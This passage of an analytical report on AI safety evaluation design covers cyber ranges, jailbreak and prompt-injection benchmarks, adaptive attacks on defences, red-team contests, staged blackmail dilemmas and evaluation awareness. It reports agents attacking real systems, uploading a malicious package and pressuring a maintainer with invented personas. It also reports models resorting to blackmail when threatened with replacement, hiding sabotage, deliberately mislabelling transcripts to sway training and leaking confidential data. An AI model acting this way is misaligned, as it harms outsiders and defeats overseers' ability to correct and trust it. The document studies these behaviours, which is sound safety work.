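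Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. Despite the apparent conflict, this finding and the model's record on Zero Energy could easily both be right about the systems involved, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy had a faulty router, missing updates and a disabled login protection.

AISI wrote in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring, real-time response, and software that detects attacks on individual machines. Zero Energy's automatic security software is a step in that direction. Testing against a human security team would be better but much more expensive. Defending against GPT-6 Astra's eleven completed runs would have taken such a team about 470 hours, based on the median run time. The team would also have known from the first day that somebody was attacking.

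### The incident of July 2026

In July, an AISI test accidentally set AI agents against human defenders who had not been warned. AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' safeguards and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten runs, agents used that access to act against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August.

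Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI recorded, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and shut everything down within an hour.

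The maintainer's refusal and AISI's alarm are better evidence about ordinary vigilance than an announced exercise would be, because nobody was expecting an attack. The evidence is mixed, since a careful person stopped the worst attempt but AISI's general monitoring took up to three days to raise the alarm. AISI found no real-world harm from the attempts, though it says several came close to causing it.

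The design of the exercise helped cause the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding the intended scope, but agents sometimes exceeded it even with the right instructions. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and the security expert Bruce Schneier observed that they went beyond their assignment without breaking any explicit prohibition (Schneier on Security, *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). AISI could not establish to what extent the agents believed the test was fictional.

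Internet access also meant that the runs were no longer independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A later run could therefore succeed partly because of an earlier one. Treating such runs as independent samples would make the measured success rate look more certain than it was.

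### Testing without the internet

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most evaluation work around the start of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during each run and changes to test design. Staff must now justify granting internet access, which used to be the default. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access.

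Keeping agents offline protects outsiders but makes Red less like a real attacker. AISI had allowed internet access to give agents the tools a criminal would have, a purpose OpenAI also describes in its account of the incident. An offline agent cannot look up a newly published weakness or download a program that exploits it. The Astra models built some of their own tools on Zero Energy, and a connected attacker might have found some of these ready-made, so their times of 15.4 and 42.6 hours may be longer than a criminal would need. An offline agent also cannot trick a real supplier or employee. This is a common way into companies, but no responsible tester could let an agent try it on strangers.

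Internet access can make a test easier than a real attack, because the answers may be online. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found agents retrieving published solutions to the challenges they were supposed to solve. No criminal could download a guide to a company's private network, so an agent that finds one for a range looks more dangerous than it is. Organisers could prevent this without making the test unrealistically hard by giving Red an offline library of the tools, manuals and known vulnerabilities that any attacker could find, with solutions to the range removed.

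## Fixed prompts, adaptive attackers and instructions in AI red-teaming

In the cyber tests, an AI model played Red. When developers test whether a model refuses harmful requests, the model is the target, and they must choose how to attack it. They can send it a fixed list of prompts, let an automated attacker revise its prompts after each reply, or invite people to try whatever they like.

### From fixed lists to open contests

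*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent fixed-list test. It uses 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories such as violent crime and hate. The testers give each model the requests in plain form and again rewritten with known jailbreak techniques, and a model's answers don't affect what it receives next. Eight open-weight models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the rewritten ones.

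An automated attacker adapts its prompts to the target's answers. It sends a prompt, scores the response, and writes new versions of the prompts that came closest to working. People follow the same process more slowly, but often with more imagination.

A fixed list therefore sits at the scripted end of the scale and an open contest near the free-play end. The comparison with wargames is limited because Blue usually doesn't play, so the tester has no opponent who responds. A list of jailbreaks is also an unusual script because it records earlier free play, in which somebody invented each prompt and found that it worked, generally on an older model. It resembles the submarine attacks that Western Approaches command re-enacted, and it goes out of date in the same way.

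### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of attacker can matter by re-testing twelve defences with adaptive attackers, which change their methods in response to the defence. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent acts against its user.

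Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues exceeded 90% against most of them.

| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Adds wording that stresses the user's real request or tells the model to resist | Above 95% |
| Training (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96–100% |
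| Filtering (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard) | Uses a separate model to screen text | Above 90% for three; 71% for PIGuard |
| Secret checks (Data Sentinel, MELON) | Runs a hidden test that an injected instruction should disturb | Every attempt for Data Sentinel; 95% for MELON |

MetaSecAlign had the clearest reversal, with the attack success rate rising from a reported 2% on a fixed set of attacks to 96% under adaptive attacks. Against MELON, knowing how the defence worked raised the automated attacker's success rate from 76% to 95%.

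Part of the increase could come from extra attempts rather than adaptation. In the prompt-injection tests, the fixed attack used one standard template, while the automated search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario and needed only one success. By the repeated-attempts formula, even an attacker that learned nothing and had a 0.5% chance per try would succeed 98% of the time over 800 tries. But in the scenarios the search broke, the median number of queries was only 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. With 50 tries, the same attacker would succeed only 22% of the time, so adaptation probably explains much of the increase. Giving the fixed test 800 different old prompts would have separated the effect of adaptation from that of extra attempts.

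The results for one model, GPT-5 Mini, show what a fixed test can miss.

| Defence added to GPT-5 Mini | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% |

The fixed attack never worked, even with no defence, so it could not show whether any of the defences helped. The adaptive search suggests that PIGuard and Spotlighting helped and that PromptGuard did not. This is also one reason not to conclude from the study that all twelve defences are worthless. Nasr and colleagues think a bigger attack budget would probably defeat GPT-5 Mini too, but they deliberately assume an attacker with plenty of computing power. A defence that fails against such an attacker may still stop one with less. A defence can also make a model much less useful, as when PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-5 Mini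 completed from 72% to 54%.

### People against the automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat every challenge. Of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69%.

This comparison favors the people, because it treats hundreds of them as a single attacker and gives the search only one run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. The contest is therefore good evidence that a crowd finds attacks one automated run misses, but weak evidence that a skilled person beats a machine. Language models have also improved greatly since 2025, so automated attackers built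 on them may have caught up.

### Why a defence does well on a list it knows

Developers often build a defence using examples of known attacks and then test it on similar ones. A filter can learn to spot the stock phrases in those examples without learning what makes a request harmful. It then blocks the known prompts but lets through a new one that asks for the same thing in different words. Its high test score overstates how well it works, as the Y-12 guards' results did when they had seen the scenarios beforehand.

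*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. The most accurate filter overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

The two sets differ in more than novelty. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones, so a filter that let almost everything through would do better on the public set. But this difference cannot explain most of Qwen3Guard's fall. Even if it classified every harmless public prompt correctly, it must have caught about 85% of the public attacks, and it caught at most 36% of the new ones. The new attacks may also have been harder, since many posed as business or research requests.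 Young suspects that the filters had seen the public prompts in training. This is plausible, but the test does not prove it. A small gap is also not enough to recommend a filter, because a filter that did equally badly on both sets would have no gap.

How much this matters depends on how many attackers write their own attacks. Suppose a filter stops every attack on a public list and 40% of new ones. If nine in ten attackers copy from the list, 6% of attacks will succeed, compared with 60% if all of them write their own. A fixed list can therefore give a reasonable estimate of the danger from people who paste in attacks they found online. Nasr and colleagues also accept that filters can usefully block unsophisticated attacks.

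### The case for fixed lists

Fixed lists of prompts are cheap, and testers can reuse them later or on a rival's model. Free play makes comparisons as hard in AI red-teaming as in wargames. In one scenario of Nasr and colleagues' contest, 28.8% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defence, and 43.7% succeeded with Spotlighting added. Participants may have been more skilled or more practised when they attacked the defended version, though Spotlighting could conceivably have made the model weaker. Testing both versions with the same fixed list removes differences in attackers' skill and practice.

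Maple and colleagues make good use of this advantage. They compare the same requests with and without jailbreaks, under the same scoring rules, and keep the attacks private so that developers can't easily tune their models to them. They call the resulting difference the "resilience gap":

resilience gap = safe-answer rate for plain requests − safe-answer rate under attack

Across the eight models, the average gap was 7.57 percentage points. It was about 21 points for the three smaller models, so if every model counts equally, the average for the five larger ones was roughly zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that such models may recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it contains, though scoring errors could also contribute. Such a model would look very secure when tested on the list but might still answer the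 same request in an unfamiliar form.

The benchmark covers only known techniques, and each attack is a single message. It can show that one model resists those techniques better than another, which helps a company choose between the models.

### A competition and the list it produced

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan AI. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by making about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times (3.2% of attempts). An attack generally counted only if it made the agent do something harmful and left no sign of it in the agent's final reply to its user.

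The participants could write anything, but only within the organisers' 41 scenarios. Each scenario fixed the user's task, the place where the attacker could hide text, and the harmful action to aim for. Participants also saw the whole conversation so far, which an outsider usually cannot see. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind. That claim is too strong, because the rates average over everyone who entered, and a skilled attacker could do much better than average.

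Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants beat Opus at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final scoring, and Gemini in all 37. A few people had a large influence on these results. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and four individuals wrote every attack in four of those families. The largest family worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so several models might have looked safer if its author had not taken part.

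The organisers then turned 2,679 of the successful attacks into a fixed list and ran it against all the models, which changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the contest by a wide margin, but 45% of the attacks on the list worked on it, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked on other models 44–81% of the time, whereas none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The choice of attacks can therefore favour some models even when every model faces the same list, and a list made up mainly of attacks that beat weak models will make a strong model look almost invulnerable.

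Gray Swan AI has continued to run rounds of the contest, up to August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). New rounds keep the attacks up to date, but they make it harder to tell whether models have improved, because the scenarios and participants change too.

### Changing only the instructions

Attackers in a red-team exercise are first told what to look for, and Feffer and colleagues examined how much those instructions affect the results. They looked at 228 earlier exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 were automated. The instructions varied along 13 dimensions, including length, how narrowly they named the harm, whether they gave examples or definitions, what expertise they required, what they prohibited and how they rewarded success.

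The researchers then ran an experiment with the instructions from five real exercises. A language model rewrote each set for three types of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 new sets. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each new set, refined them with a standard automated method and used them on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model scored the replies. After technical failures, 20,812 results remained.

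| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

How specific the instructions were had a small effect, which depended on the type of harm. For physical harm and loss of autonomy, the attacks' success rate fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Naming a harm more precisely also changes what the attacker asks for. The most specific instructions on physical harm asked about making a poison at home, which models have strong safeguards against. Broad instructions allow milder requests that a model is more likely to answer. A higher success rate with broad instructions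 could therefore mean that the attacks found more harm, or only that they found less serious harm.

The figures for examples and definitions look more impressive but rest on weaker evidence. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the type of harm and the level of detail, but they did not separately add or remove examples and definitions, which came with the five original texts. The 7-point gap for examples therefore comes from comparing a few texts that also differ in tone, length and purpose. When they repeated the experiment with a stronger attacker and allowed for differences between the texts, neither effect was clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.08 for examples and 0.18 for definitions), although both were in the same direction as before.

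Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of target model. A typical change of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of model by 1.31. Those changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. But the similarity between the two effects depends on which models they compared. Adding a much better defended commercial model raised the typical effect of changing the model to a factor of about 5.7. Instructions can easily reverse the ranking of two similar models, but they are unlikely to make a weak model look as safe as a very strong one.

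### AI attackers in place of people

No people took part in the simulated attacks, although all five original texts came from exercises with human testers. Language models are sensitive to details of wording that a person might skim past. The AI attacker may also have safety training, and Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may trigger refusals. If it is the attacker that refuses, definitions would lower its success rate for a reason that doesn't obviously apply to human testers, who might find a clear definition helpful.

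People can also depart from their instructions. A tester who notices something alarming can follow it up or ask the organisers whether it counts, and a bored one can stop trying. The simulation could not capture any of this. It is still fairly good evidence about automated red-teaming, because a model does receive such instructions there and because a stronger attacker produced similar patterns. For human exercises, it suggests a hypothesis, which organisers could test by randomly assigning participants different instructions.

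### Who takes part and what they earn

In the five original exercises, the choice of testers and rules determined which harms the testers looked for. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to make a chatbot say offensive and harmful things. Meta asked for offensive language, defined the term and limited messages to 30 words. That limit ruled out any attack that needs a long story to set it up. Neither exercise would have revealed whether an agent could leak medical records.

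Expertise affects what testers can recognise as well as what they can do. A South Korean exercise looked for stereotypes about one social group and recruited people who had experienced those stereotypes. An outsider might see nothing wrong with a reply that repeated them. Another exercise paid cybersecurity professionals $2,000 for ten hours of attacking computer systems, a job that few crowdworkers could do. Its rules prohibited destructive actions such as deleting data but told testers to document whether these were feasible. This protected the systems, but it meant relying on the testers' judgement about whether the worst attacks would have worked.

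Prizes influence which of the harms allowed by the rules participants pursue. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge, which encouraged participants to keep refining attacks that already worked but gave them little reason to develop long, patient deceptions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger contest than Dziemian and colleagues', with nearly 2,000 participants and 1.8 million attempts. The contest offered $171,800 in prizes for the number of successful attacks, speed and being the first to break a model.

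Paying participants for each success encourages them to pursue easy harms. Suppose a participant has ten hours, and one kind of harm takes 15 minutes to produce while a more serious kind takes five hours. They can produce the first kind 40 times or the second twice. Unless the serious harm pays at least 20 times as much, a participant who wants the money will ignore it, and the organisers may conclude that it is rare. Prizes for the first success in each scenario reduce this problem, but only for harms that already have a scenario. Organisers could also set aside some prize money for harmful behaviour that no scenario describes, though judges would have to decide case by case what deserved a prize.

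## Staged dilemmas and models that recognise a test

In a staged dilemma, the organisers write a scenario, give the model a job in it, and see whether the model deceives, blackmails or sabotages anyone. Nobody asks the model for something harmful or hides an instruction in material it will read, as red-teamers do when they attack a chatbot. The organisers want to measure the model's propensity (what it tends to do unasked) rather than its capability (what it can do when told to). The control team plays every other role, so the model's choices are the only part of the exercise that the organisers don't decide.

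### How a script can produce blackmail

A script makes blackmail likely if it gives the model a motive, supplies compromising information and removes harmless options. Removing those options can change the result greatly, even with the same model. Suppose a model learns that its company will replace it. It protests to its managers 60% of the time, asks a colleague for help 30%, accepts the decision 9% and resorts to blackmail 1%. If the script rules out protest and help, and the model chooses between the other two options in the same proportion as before, the blackmail rate rises to 1/(9 + 1), or 10%.

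According to DeepLearning.AI's *Good Models, Bad Choices*, Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" study, published in June 2025, gave 16 models from several developers an email account at an invented company and the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The models then read emails revealing that the company was changing its goals, that it would replace them immediately, and that the executive in charge was hiding an affair. The models were also told that other decision-makers were unavailable and would not change their minds.

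Every model attempted blackmail in at least some runs. Claude Opus 4 did so 96% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 95%, GPT-4.1 80% and DeepSeek-R1 79%. The researchers counted a run as blackmail only if an AI judge classified the response that way and a text search confirmed that the model had sent a threat to the right address.

They also removed parts of the motive. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, wrote that a conflict of goals and a threat of replacement were each enough to cause harmful behaviour, according to a post quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*

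| | No threat of replacement | Threat of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict of goals | Harmless, with one exception | Some harmful behaviour |
| Conflict of goals | Some harmful behaviour | Blackmail by every model |

Lynch also wrote that the team had gone through hundreds of prompts to get Claude to blackmail anyone. The 96% is therefore the rate for a script that the researchers selected because it worked. If they had tried 300 scripts and the other 299 had produced no blackmail, the average rate across all 300 would have been 0.3%. But they had tuned the script on Claude, and it then worked on every other developer's model too, so they had probably not just found a quirk of one model.

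### The objection that the scenarios are contrived

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares such studies with 1960s and 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. The trainers reported remarkable conversations, but when the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, suspect that some scenario writers are doing the same with AI models. They point out that, according to the blackmail study's own supplementary material, the script ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

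Summerfield and colleagues also question what the behaviour means. A model that receives conflicting instructions may waver between them, which sounds sinister only if one of the instructions is to shut down. Nobody would worry if a model wavered after a prompt told it to recommend one dessert and then mentioned that another was better. A model may also be playing the part that the story seems to call for. They compare it to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly, since the performance doesn't show how the actor behaves at home.

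Defenders of these tests reply that developers train their models never to blackmail people, even in strange circumstances, so a single clear case shows that the training has failed somewhere. The situation may be very rare, but a widely used model will encounter many rare situations. If a model handles a billion conversations a day and one in ten million resembles the scenario, a 96% blackmail rate would mean 96 attempts a day. If only one in a hundred billion does, it would mean about one attempt every hundred days.

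Both arguments are sound, but they concern different quantities. The 96% figure does not estimate how often models blackmail people in ordinary use, because the study did not measure how often such situations arise. The contrivance objection is right about that. But the reply is also right that the rate is above zero in at least one situation that a developer would want to rule out. The remaining disagreement is over whether a model would treat a real situation as it treated the written one. If it was only playing a role in the test, and would not do so in a real situation, the 96 attempts a day would not happen.

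Summerfield and colleagues also complain that the field relies on anecdotes. That criticism is fair for the story that GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker and deceived him into solving a test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The criticism is much weaker against the blackmail result, which the researchers obtained repeatedly from 16 models.

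### Changing one sentence of the script

Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to use control conditions that change only one feature of the scenario. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment on AI judges, which are models that grade the behaviour of other models. Each judge read a transcript in which a model refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because obeying would have helped with mass surveillance. The judge had to label the model compliant or non-compliant, and non-compliant was correct.

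When the prompt said that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train future models out of such behaviour, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of calls. The error rate fell to 17% when the prompt said that the "compliant" transcripts would serve as the bad examples, and it was 28% when the prompt stated no consequence. The transcripts were the same each time, so the model's labels depended on what the prompt said they would be used for, and confusion about the word "compliant" cannot explain the difference.

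The researchers then gave the judges a harmless way out by letting them decline to choose a label.

| Judge | Wrong labels when it had to choose | Wrong labels when it could decline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 27% |

Most of the false labelling disappeared once there was an honest alternative, which supports the view that closed-off options inflate these results. The missing option cannot explain the false labelling that remained. Judges from other developers made far fewer errors in the original version, but this doesn't show that they are more honest in general, because the researchers had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models often treat as morally important.

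Lynch and colleagues also ran less tightly scripted scenarios, in which an AI "auditor" improvises the other characters and the results of the model's actions. In one, the model works for a company that is about to publish an exaggerated safety claim, and the model's internal warnings fail. The auditor was told never to suggest going to outsiders. Models sent confidential information outside the company in nine of 260 runs, or about 3%. Earlier drafts with a more active human go-between produced higher rates from Claude Opus 4.5, so the same model looked more or less prone to leaking depending on how active one supporting character was.

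In another scenario, a model helps to run an AI experiment it has objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Only one of the other 11 models hid any interference, and it did so once in 20 runs. The script therefore did not force models to hide interference, but the researchers had developed it partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and might have found equally effective scripts for other models if they had looked.

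### How recognising a test changes the result

A model may behave differently if something in the scenario reveals that it is a test. Researchers call the ability to notice this "evaluation awareness". *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, or mention it without changing its behaviour.

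The resulting bias can go either way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a follow-up to AISI's July incident, points out that a model may do more harm if it takes its surroundings for a simulation, where nobody can get hurt. The test would then overstate the danger. But if the model realises that somebody is checking its conduct, it may behave better than usual, and the test would understate the danger.

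The size of the bias depends on how often the model recognises the test and how much its behaviour changes when it does. Let a be the share of runs in which it recognises the test, t its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and r its rate in real use. If it behaves normally in the other runs, then:

measured rate = a × t + (1 − a) × r

design bias = a × (t − r)

If a model misbehaves 5% of the time in real use and recognises one test in five, behaving perfectly in the tests it recognises would lower its measured rate of misbehaviour to 4%. If it treated those tests as a game and misbehaved in half of them, the measured rate would be 14%.

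*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models showed far more test awareness in traditional evaluations than in real traffic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which some models voiced suspicion of a test in 17% to 21% of AI-run scenarios. Counting such remarks misses any recognition that a model does not state. The paper also cites a study in which researchers showed models a transcript from a test and one from real use, and asked which looked more like real use. The models judged the test less realistic 95% of the time. That figure probably overstates the problem, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not be looking for one while it works.

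The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Lynch and colleagues report that when Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that represents test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. The 0% rate had therefore depended at least partly on that activity, though suppressing it may also have disturbed something else. In the experiment that Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged, the model hid its interference in seven of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion of a test and in four of the other eight, but these numbers are too small to show a difference.

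*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the tests. Refusing was reasonable because the evaluator could not assume that the model would behave equally well outside the tests, even if recognition often makes no difference.

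### Human players know that they are in a game

People in a wargame know it is a game, which can also bias the result in either direction. A player may take risks because the ships aren't real, while a guard who expects a mock attack watches the fence more closely than usual.

But organisers of human exercises at least know which participants are aware of the exercise. If every team in a crisis game knows that no real city is at risk, the effect of that knowledge may largely cancel out when organisers compare the teams. It is less likely to cancel out when they compare AI models. Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion in 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, while no model from another developer did so in more than two of 20. A difference in behaviour between two models could therefore partly reflect how easily each one recognises the test.

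Human players also know when the game has ended. The actor in Summerfield and colleagues' example can safely play a gangster because he knows when he is off stage. Even an actor who was gentle at home would be dangerous if he went out in the street and believed he was still performing.

### Models that called the real internet a simulation

Claude models made that kind of mistake in some of the incidents Anthropic assessed in September 2026. In four capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside company, the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into real systems.

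In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password that the model used to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning throughout the run, the model described the internet as simulated.

In July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value and attributed the incidents to operational failures, but it withdrew that explanation in September. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the evidence from the run one piece at a time, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated only 1% of it as coming from real systems.

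Anthropic's researchers also reran the scenario from just before the model committed to the upload, with different evidence. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model said it was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it kept acting outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. What the model said about its surroundings was a poor guide to what it would do. Only an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and in 22% of those reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do it.

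Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, and the model still acted against it in about two-thirds of reruns. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23%, and most of those cases were harmless browsing. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

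Two of the exercises had also accidentally blocked a harmless option. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own target, which made the task impossible, and tried eight times to give up, but the command to end the task did not work. An unreleased research model lost its target when a machine shut down, and attacked neighbouring machines instead. When the researchers gave that model a way to stop without penalty, it stopped every time within four turns of losing the target.

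Harm that a model does under such an instruction can be only partly dismissed on the grounds that the model was told nothing is real, as Anthropic's attempt to recreate the incidents in an actual simulation shows. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so their rates are a poor estimate of what they would do in a setting they believed was real. Their rates are also probably too high for an ordinary simulation, because the AI auditor was trying to provoke harm.

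But a model can do real damage by mistaking a real setting for a fake one. If it does harm only when it makes that mistake, then:

real harm rate = chance of mistaking real for fake × harm rate when it thinks the setting is fake

Suppose a model does harm in 40% of the settings it thinks are fake. If it mistakes one in a hundred real settings for fake ones, those mistakes will lead it to do harm in 0.4% of real settings. If an instruction wrongly describes real settings as simulations and the model believes it nine times in ten, the rate in those settings is 36%. Harm under a "this is a simulation" instruction is therefore good evidence about real settings where somebody has given the same instruction in error, and much weaker evidence about other real settings. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards mistaking real settings for fake ones because so much of their training takes place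 in simulations.

Good behaviour under the instruction is more reassuring, because the model had an excuse to misbehave and did not use it, unless it guessed that the instruction was there to test it. The incidents cannot be used to estimate how often models cause harm when they face an impossible task with a route to the real internet. Anthropic found seven harmful runs by searching hundreds of millions of transcripts for signs of trouble, and it does not know how often that situation arises.

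### Making the scenarios more realistic

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make AI-run scenarios harder to recognise. For each move, the auditor drafts four versions and revises each one twice, using criticism from a copy of the model under test. The copy then picks the version that looks most like real use. To measure the result, the researchers asked the model to choose the more realistic of two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use. If the model could not tell them apart, it would choose the test transcript 50% of the time.

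| Model | Test chosen as more realistic, before | After | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The tests became more realistic but were still easy to spot. The figures may overstate the improvement, since copies of the same model helped to improve the scenarios and then judged them. However, judges based on other models found that the models under test also voiced less suspicion of being tested, though GPT-5.5 had voiced very little to begin with.

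The original, unrealistic scripts had produced some failures and hidden others. Much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour in those tests consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, which it took when the script combined proof of wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody else to turn to. The realistic versions did not contain that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the company instead, as critics of contrived scenarios would expect. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had refused to go along with harm when it was stated openly in the original scripts, began to do so when the harm was buried in routine work.

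*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes an attempt to find out what makes a model suspect that it is being tested. Researchers took tasks that AISI staff had given to Claude Code, a programming agent, and reran them inside the test software. If a task makes the model suspicious only there, the software is the cause. Suspicion that the task would also raise in real use is part of the model's normal behaviour, so the researchers need not remove it from the test.

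OpenAI has gone further by using no written scenario. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the results to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release, then checked the forecasts against real traffic. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of prompts chosen because they had caused problems before.

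It was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming the rates would not change from the previous model. It also predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", but the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real system, particularly in the tools the model could use.

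Replaying conversations also cannot replace staged dilemmas for very rare situations. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations. If one conversation in ten million resembles the blackmail scenario, a sample of that size would contain 0.13 of them on average. An organiser who wants to know what a model would do in that scenario therefore still has to write it.

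## What a successful attack or a clean result supports

A staged dilemma can show that blackmail is possible without showing how often it would happen in ordinary use, or whether a rival's model is less prone to it. People draw all three kinds of conclusion from staged attacks, and each kind has different design requirements.

### Possibility, rate and comparison

| Claim | Example | What the design must provide |
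|---|---|---|
| An attack is possible | Red can reach the customer database | One genuine success, using only what the real attacker would have |
| It succeeds at a certain rate | Red reaches the database in 38% of attempts | Attacks and targets that represent the real ones, a count of every attempt, and a scoring rule with known errors |
| One system is safer than another | Red finds this network harder than its rival | The same question put to both systems, and errors that affect both equally |

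A single successful attack can show that an attack is possible under the conditions of the exercise, but someone has to check that the success was genuine. If the exercise's control staff give the red team a password, for example, a successful theft shows that someone with a password can steal the data.

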